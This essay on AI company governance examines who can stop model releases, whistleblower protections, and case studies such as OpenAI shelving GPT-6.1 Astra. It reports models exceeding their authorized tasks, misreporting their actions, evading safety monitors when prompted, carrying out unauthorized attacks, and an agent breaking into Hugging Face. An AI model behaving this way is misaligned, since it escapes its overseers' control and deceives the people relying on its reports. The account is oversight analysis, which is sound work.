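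The strongest check is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under Appendix B, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When the company restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed that the committee could halt a release even if the model met OpenAI's risk thresholds.

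That is a real power to stop a release, and the chief executive does not hold it. But the committee can use it only if it knows there is a reason to stop the release. Appendix B gives the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require leadership to tell it, before a release, that the Safety Advisory Group objected. Wells Fargo's directors also had the right to ask questions, but for years they did not know enough to ask the right ones.

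The 2026 document sounds stricter. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and it must record why it considers the risk acceptable. But leadership still decides whether the risk is acceptable, so the rule binds leadership only after it has concluded that the risk is too high.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it did so because an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and because a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. OpenAI confirmed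 in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra had reached it. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards, which it now considered sufficient.

Some of the new safeguards stop work automatically unless someone can justify continuing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits, can block its use inside the company. Automated monitors also track the model at work. The company halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The investigators of the Columbia accident also wanted NASA to put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing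 cost of the work it covers. But an engineer who can halt one process has no vote on whether the company should sell the model.

The Safety Advisory Group also depends on the staff who write its reports. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

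Outsiders are getting more access to OpenAI. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, publication and discussions with employees. These assessments may help concerns reach people the chief executive does not employ. Under the Preparedness Framework, though, outside experts only add to the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group considers.

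### Anthropic: an officer, a board and a trust

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. The officer also reviews major contracts, monitors whether the safety work has enough resources and settles questions about what the company's scaling policy means. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out these duties, took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version that year.

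Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Company experts write a draft, and colleagues check it for weak arguments and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send the report, the colleagues' criticisms and their own decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

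On paper, the Responsible Scaling Officer has something close to sign-off power, because the policy requires approval from both the officer and the chief executive. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them, and it does not specify who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can remove them. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses, the refusal may only delay the decision.

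In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder has excellent access to the decision and is much harder to push aside than a newly hired compliance officer. But he also has a large stake in the company and helps build the models he might have to refuse. NASA's critics objected to a similar arrangement at the Johnson Space Center, where one official had to review his own work.

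The board and the trust normally hear about a Risk Report after its approval. They have to approve it themselves only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Suppose Anthropic finds that a model would substantially help people planning cyberattacks, but that a rival already sells one that is just as helpful. Anthropic might argue that its own model would add little to the danger. A company could use that argument to justify almost anything its rivals have already done, so it makes sense to require a second opinion.

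This provision has mattered more since version 3.0, from February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now says that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, points out that the company can use a Risk Report to announce that the industry's risk is unacceptably high, even if it then decides to proceed.

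However, the trigger for the extra approval is vague. It depends on whether the comparison with rivals played "a major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for questions of interpretation. The officer could therefore influence whether a decision has to go to the board.

The trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing reviewers. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version also leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers receive the report around the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may come too late to affect the original decision.

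Employees who think Anthropic has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company must investigate, keep a record and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, and may tell the public.

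This is better protection than Wells Fargo's investigators had, since their 2004 warning never got past middle management. But the procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so a researcher who thinks the company followed every rule and still made a reckless decision would have to use another route. Anthropic also mentions, in its list of voluntary commitments, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Suggestions made in the forum do not have to appear in the quarterly update to the board.

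At least 200 employees also see the unredacted Risk Report, so executives would find it hard to publish a misleading summary without someone noticing.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on review councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff would draw up a response plan when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. The plan would go for approval to bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The wording left unclear which council had to agree and whether one could overrule another.

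The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026, the index found it still unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. The councils may well delay models in private, and Google may have good reasons not to discuss it. But a safety researcher there needs to know whose refusal would stop a deployment, and so does anyone trying to judge whether the councils have real authority.

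Meta's published safety framework explains more fully how the company identifies risks, but the Future of Life Institute still wants it to make its danger thresholds measurable and have someone audit compliance. At xAI, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to deploy. An employee who objected to a release there could prove that the model had exceeded a threshold without triggering any formal consequence.

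| Role or body | Appointment | Removal | Access | Power to stop a release | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | One-year terms; no stated protection during a term | Receives test results and safeguard reports | None | Staff may request a summary; no duty to publish rejected advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | No rule in the two frameworks | Can demand reports from leadership | Can halt a release | No duty to publish its objections |
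| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Not specified | Reviews Risk Reports and complaints about breaches | Must approve, with the chief executive; no rule for a deadlock | Anthropic publishes Risk Reports with redactions |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees choose new ones | No rule in the scaling policy | Regular briefings; normally sees Risk Reports after approval | Must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Can request an outside review, public or private |
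| Google DeepMind's councils | Unclear | Unclear | Review plans for models near a danger level | Unclear | No clear duty to publish objections |
| Meta and xAI | No clearly identified equivalent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear at Meta; no formal link to thresholds at xAI | No clear duty to publish objections |

Nobody in the table has protection against removal as explicit as an inspector general's, and even that protection proved weak. Where an entry is "not specified", the company may have an unpublished internal rule.

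### How the Safety Index graded governance

The index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned it. A panel of seven outside researchers and governance specialists then graded each company in each area from A to F, against an absolute standard rather than relative to its rivals.

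For governance and accountability, the index gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. It criticizes the companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking independent audits and clear decision authority. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Among other changes, it recommends changing leadership's ability to override OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

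The governance grade covers only part of what matters for a conscience role. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. Rules about who can stop a release seem to fit better under "risk governance", which counts towards a separate grade for safety frameworks. The gap between the leading companies was smaller on that grade, from a B− for Anthropic to a C for Google DeepMind.

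The panelists chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute published only the averages, so a grade of B could mean that all seven panelists broadly agreed or that some would have given an A and others a C. A company that ignored the questionnaire, as xAI did, may score badly partly because the panel had less evidence. The grades are a reasonable guide to which companies have published credible rules, but they do not measure whether an objection ever changed a release.

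### What departing employees had to sign

Until 2024, the greatest obstacle for former employees who wanted to criticize OpenAI was often the contract they signed on leaving. In May of that year, the news site Vox reported that the contract barred them from ever disparaging the company or revealing that the contract existed. Departing staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth far more than a year's salary.

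An agreement of this kind costs the company little because employees know what they could lose and keep quiet without being sued. The public cannot know that they have agreed to do so, so the silence of former staff was not a reliable sign that they had no complaints.

After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so. It removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them, keeping the terms only where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns, which the Preparedness Framework lets any employee use to report possible violations.

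Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic goes further and promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Disclosure matters because a secret agreement is difficult for others to challenge.

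Employees at both companies must still keep trade secrets and other information confidential. A former researcher can say that he thinks a model is dangerous, but he may not be free to publish the test results that convinced him. If he can't, the company can dismiss his warning as an opinion. The policy is also voluntary, and the board can change it.

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but judged that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to speak up is likely to pay more attention to what happened to the last person who spoke up than to the wording of the policy.

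### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these employees legal protection. It applies to companies that train the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one.

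The definition of a covered employee includes only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law therefore protects a safety researcher who tests whether a model can help make a weapon, but it may not protect a product engineer who sees the same result or a contractor hired to run the test. The engineer could turn to California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, not warnings about a danger that may be legal.

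Covered employees can make a protected report if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds include expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. A researcher who found that a chatbot was making many users' depression worse could not rely on this ground, even if she expected hundreds of deaths over a year, because they would not come from a single incident of a listed kind.

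The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who learns that his company skipped a promised test can report that as a breach of the act without proving that a catastrophe might follow. This works only if the company has broken a commitment in its framework. OpenAI's rules allow leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so reporting such a rejection would not by itself be reporting a violation. The employee would need evidence that leadership had released a model it knew to be above the acceptable level of risk, or that the model posed a catastrophic danger.

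Reports are protected if they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Reports to journalists are not protected. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing.

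The monthly update may encourage employees to report concerns when they would otherwise expect nothing to happen. The quarterly rule gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive. But a company could release a model during the three months between reports, before its directors read the warning.

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the protected report probably contributed to the company's action against him. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. That would make it harder to disguise a retaliatory dismissal as part of a reorganization, as Moore believed HBOS had done. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

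Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Because the rules for large developers start at $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The company pays the fine, so an executive who ordered the violation might not pay anything.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees will depend on the state's general labor law, which is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It covers current and former employees and many contractors, whatever their job. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with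 no threshold of 50 people. Employees who go to a public authority must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence.

Since August 2026, the European Union's existing whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. The rules can also protect a disclosure to the press if the authorities fail to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. California's act has no such provision. The European Commission opened an online channel for anonymous reports about AI in November 2025.

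The EU rules protect people who report breaches of EU law, so they may not cover a warning about a lawful but dangerous release. They are also much easier for someone who works in Europe to use. A researcher in San Francisco could send the Commission a report, but if an American employer then dismissed him, he would probably have to seek a remedy in an American court.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of advanced models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities, and to remind staff of the company's whistleblower policy every year. They should also let staff challenge decisions about risk. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

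No federal law in the United States specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. It would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide, whereas SB 53 covers only safety staff. The bill would protect them when they report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal an AI system, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

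Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won could get the job back with double back pay, and an employer could not use a contract or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away. Reinstatement would be especially valuable to safety staff, because someone who wins only money is no longer inside the company to object to the next release. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

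## What happened when AI safety and ethics staff objected

Outsiders usually learn about a dispute inside an AI developer when someone leaves and describes an objection that failed, or when the company announces that it has delayed or dropped something for safety reasons. These cases can show how a particular objection fared, but not how often objections work.

### Google's Pentagon contract

Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind with no formal say over Google's contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use", with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Turner expected Google to agree and tried to prevent it, as he recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

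He could cite several earlier promises. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of the company ruled out military use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published AI principles that excluded weapons designed to injure people. But in February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from those principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, then said in an interview that nothing about the principles had changed.

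Turner's main hope was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. He reasoned that losing Dean would hurt Google more than losing a hundred ordinary engineers. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean publicly opposed using AI for autonomous weapons and signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner also wanted him to threaten to resign. Because the final contract contained no binding limits, Turner believes Dean never made that threat, but Dean may have pressed hard in private and lost.

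At the start of April, Turner contacted Hassabis directly about a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues reviewed it and seemed enthusiastic, but they told Turner not to expect an answer for months, and the senior staff never gave him one.

On 27 April, Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The contract includes guardrails on mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without human oversight, but TNW's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes them as advisory and says the government can ask Google to adjust the safety settings. Turner heard about the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

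Google's leaders had a case for signing. Hassabis has argued that the company needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Managers also reassured staff that the military would get only API access, the usual way customers send requests to a model. Turner found this little comfort because Google probably could not see requests sent on a classified network.

Turner's objection got further than the chaplains' did after My Lai, reaching a chief executive while the decision was still open. But Hassabis runs a subsidiary, the contract was Google's, and the people he asked for an assessment did not deliver one in time. The account is one-sided, and Turner allows that the silence may have had a legitimate reason. Still, the basic sequence is probably right, because the account is specific about dates and who had the document, and the contract is public knowledge.

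It is much less likely that a prompt answer would have changed the outcome. Turner thinks the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so Google would have had to give up the deal. By then Google had seen the Pentagon respond to Anthropic's refusal by labeling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering defense contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to contracts similar to Google's, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

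The campaign may have slowed the deal. In March, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were wary of relying on Google, partly because its employees had signed the brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited Dean and several other signatories. If the report is right, his efforts had more effect on the Pentagon than on his own employer.

More than 600 other staff signed an open letter against the deal, but TNW dates it to only one day before the signing, when little was left to decide. Google employees had more success in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a military AI contract, and several resigned. Google abandoned the work. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened their bargaining power.

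In May, DeepMind workers in London asked Google to recognize two unions, which would represent about 1,000 staff. They wanted Google to restore the old weapons commitment, set up an independent ethics body and give each worker the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The union's figure of 98 percent support came from a vote of its own members at DeepMind, so it does not measure opinion among all staff. Google replied that there had been no vote to unionize and that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

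Turner left on 9 June without another job. Dean also left Google that summer, but has given no public sign that the contract was the reason.

### Computing power for Superalignment

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

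Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set computing budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

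The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, but had to set aside more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. The decision-makers had clearly heard his objection but were not persuaded.

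Kahn's sources disagreed about why the team was short of resources. Most said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman. Altman soon returned and Sutskever stopped working at the company, which left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments over resources. One source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the loss of Sutskever can explain only why it grew worse.

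For a dispute of this kind, there is good evidence that the team was short of computing power. Leike said so publicly, the six sources supported him, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares if they spoke openly.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, because it never told the team how it would count the 20 percent. If it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it owed the team 20. It could provide five units a year for four years, or one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth. Under the second schedule, the team would have no grounds for complaint until the fourth year. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, before anyone could check whether it would keep the promise.

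Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work. They favored testing models already in development over theoretical work on how to make future ones safe, so the dispute was partly about which safety research to fund. But they also had a commercial reason to give the team fewer chips, because OpenAI could not use those chips to build or run products.

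### Google and the drone contest

In January 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February the company told the government it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

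Google gave a different explanation. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that, according to the records, Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", and that a spokesperson said it wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective". Both explanations could be true, because a company already short of engineers for a project will find it easier to accept an ethical objection to it.

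The ethics review came before the withdrawal, but that does not prove it was the cause. Knowing what the reviewers concluded would help most. If they advised against the project and managers had wanted to continue, this would be one of the clearest cases of an ethics office changing a decision at a technology company. The review changed nothing if managers had already lost interest. Either way, Google had a reason to keep quiet, since telling the Pentagon that its project was unethical could have hurt the company's chances of other military work.

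Google also gave up relatively little by leaving. It lost a chance at part of a $100 million prize but kept its much broader relationship with the Pentagon. News of the withdrawal came out in late April, just as Google was agreeing to supply Gemini for classified work.

The contrast between the two decisions suggests that ethics reviewers need to know how a technology will be used. They know what a drone swarm is for, but a contract for any lawful purpose does not specify the uses, and on a classified network reviewers may never learn them. Turner took the drone case as a sign that Google's review process sometimes has real influence, but argued that nobody can weigh the benefits and harms of uses that the customer keeps secret.

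### Slowing Astra

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models in 2026 are better documented because the company announced them itself. On 7 August it disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Staff had reached that conclusion only the night before. The company paused all internal work with the model except work that met stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

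The slowdown went beyond Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, on the latest models the company meant to release. At publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems, and the company said the security work had brought "great cost and delays".

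These were real changes to what OpenAI was doing, but it is harder to say whose objection, if anyone's, produced them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. Because the company's own framework required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical threshold, staff needed test results that leaders would accept, rather than arguments that such a model was dangerous.

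OpenAI had other reasons to slow down, including its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model that played a key part, according to Fortune (2026). Also in July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office has promoted, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The Trump administration was also working out how to review models before release. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

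The threat of leaving may have given staff some collective influence. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought even more researchers would have quit if there had been no pause. He is an outsider, but his view is plausible because several senior safety staff had just left, and further departures would have been embarrassing while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

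Competition gave OpenAI a reason to keep training. A few days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue without one. OpenAI therefore slowed down with no assurance that its main rival would do the same.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the safety work delayed the release.

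The slowdown changed how OpenAI developed Astra but did not remove the concern that prompted it, and the evidence on whether the extra work made the model safer is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did in the institute's own simulations.

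### GPT-6.1 Astra

A few weeks later, OpenAI went further. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One examined whether it stayed within its authorized task, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Doing worse on both is worrying because a model might, for example, delete files it had no permission to touch and then leave that out of its summary.

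Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Under OpenAI's rules, though, leadership has the final say on a release, and Jain, an executive, gave the public explanation. It is not clear whether the researchers had to persuade leadership to delay the model or simply reported results that everyone agreed were unacceptable. In the second case, they would have supplied information to leaders who already wanted to act on it, rather than changing their minds.

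Even the second would count as influence, because without the tests the leaders might not have known about the problem until customers discovered it. Jain's remark also suggests that OpenAI compared the model with an existing standard, and a failed test is harder for an executive to dismiss than one researcher's unease. The risk managers at Berg's bank had a similar advantage, because the bank had decided in advance which loans needed their approval.

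The decision was costly, which makes it better evidence than the drone withdrawal. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson is unconvinced by the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models were, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

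OpenAI still had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses would not want an AI agent that exceeded its instructions and hid that it had done so, and a serious accident could have led to lawsuits. The company was already being criticized for the Hugging Face attack. Its agents had also accessed Australian government medical data, and OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell officials. Another incident would have been harder to excuse. There was also a broader push within the industry to slow development until safety measures caught up, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

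Despite the shelving, OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and in November it announced GPT-6.2 Astra. This would be expected if the objection was to particular faults that engineers might fix, but the lasting effect then depends on whether later versions corrected them.

Of the AI cases whose outcome is known, this is the best evidence that a safety finding can stop a release. The finding came first, and OpenAI then canceled a planned launch at some loss to itself. But nearly all the details come from OpenAI. Jackson gave the company credit for the decision but called it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it, since its competitors, or OpenAI itself next time, might choose differently.

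### Changes to OpenAI's safety teams

While its models were forcing these decisions, OpenAI was also reorganizing the staff who assess them. It had done this several times before.

| Team | What happened to it | What happened to the work or the people |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Dissolved in May 2024 | OpenAI moved its roughly 25 members to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Disbanded in October 2024 | Economic research went to the chief economist; some projects went to the new Mission Alignment team |
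| Mission Alignment | Disbanded in 2026 | Its head, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist, then left the company |
| Preparedness | Disbanded in July 2026, according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies it | Senior staff took over separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk |

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AI that could do most valuable work better than people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned when the team closed. In his farewell message, reproduced in the Obsolete Newsletter, he said he could have more influence outside the company, with more freedom to publish. He also said he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, but the message does not identify a decision that his advice changed. OpenAI had offered to support his later work, so his resignation was not simply a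 protest.

Chloé Bakalar, the company's head of ethics and reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, left in August 2026 after less than a year there. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* notes that people leave companies for many reasons and that nothing links her departure to a particular disagreement. Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems before Jain, had announced in July that he was leaving.

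The departures may have a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer left at around the same time, and one anonymous source described the changes at the top as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. The source may have wanted to reassure investors. Whatever the reason Bakalar left, a one-person ethics function ends when that person resigns, unless the company hires a replacement.

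The dispute over the Preparedness team is partly about wording. After TNW repeated the *Financial Times* report, an OpenAI spokesperson told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

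Both sides therefore agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but they disagree on whether those people still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, the former head of Preparedness, moved to research on AI systems that improve themselves. He had come from Anthropic in February, so he had led the team for only about five months.

Splitting safety work among the engineering teams might make warnings more effective. A specialist who sits with the engineers can spot a problem while they are still designing the model, whereas a separate team might write reports that nobody reads. But the specialist then depends on the people building the product, as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program. It may also be harder to notice a danger that combines several subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to avoid being shut down.

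OpenAI slowed work on Astra only days after the reported break-up, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after it. Those decisions weaken the claim that the reorganization left nobody able to stop a model. They do not show that the new arrangement is better, because the old team might have made the same decisions, and public attention was unusually strong after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's response to a failed safety test when few outsiders are watching would be better evidence.

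### What ethics staff tell researchers

Interview studies can include people who neither resigned in protest nor won a public victory. The best-known studies of AI ethics staff are now several years old. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organizations. Many said their companies acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Some did ethics work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in their appraisals.

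*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila based on 25 interviews, found that companies' published ethical commitments were often disconnected from their product decisions. Ethics staff struggled to get attention from colleagues who were rushing to launch products, and managers who rewarded measurable results had trouble valuing work that prevented harm. Frequent reorganizations also broke up working relationships, so ethics staff might have to earn the trust of new product managers.

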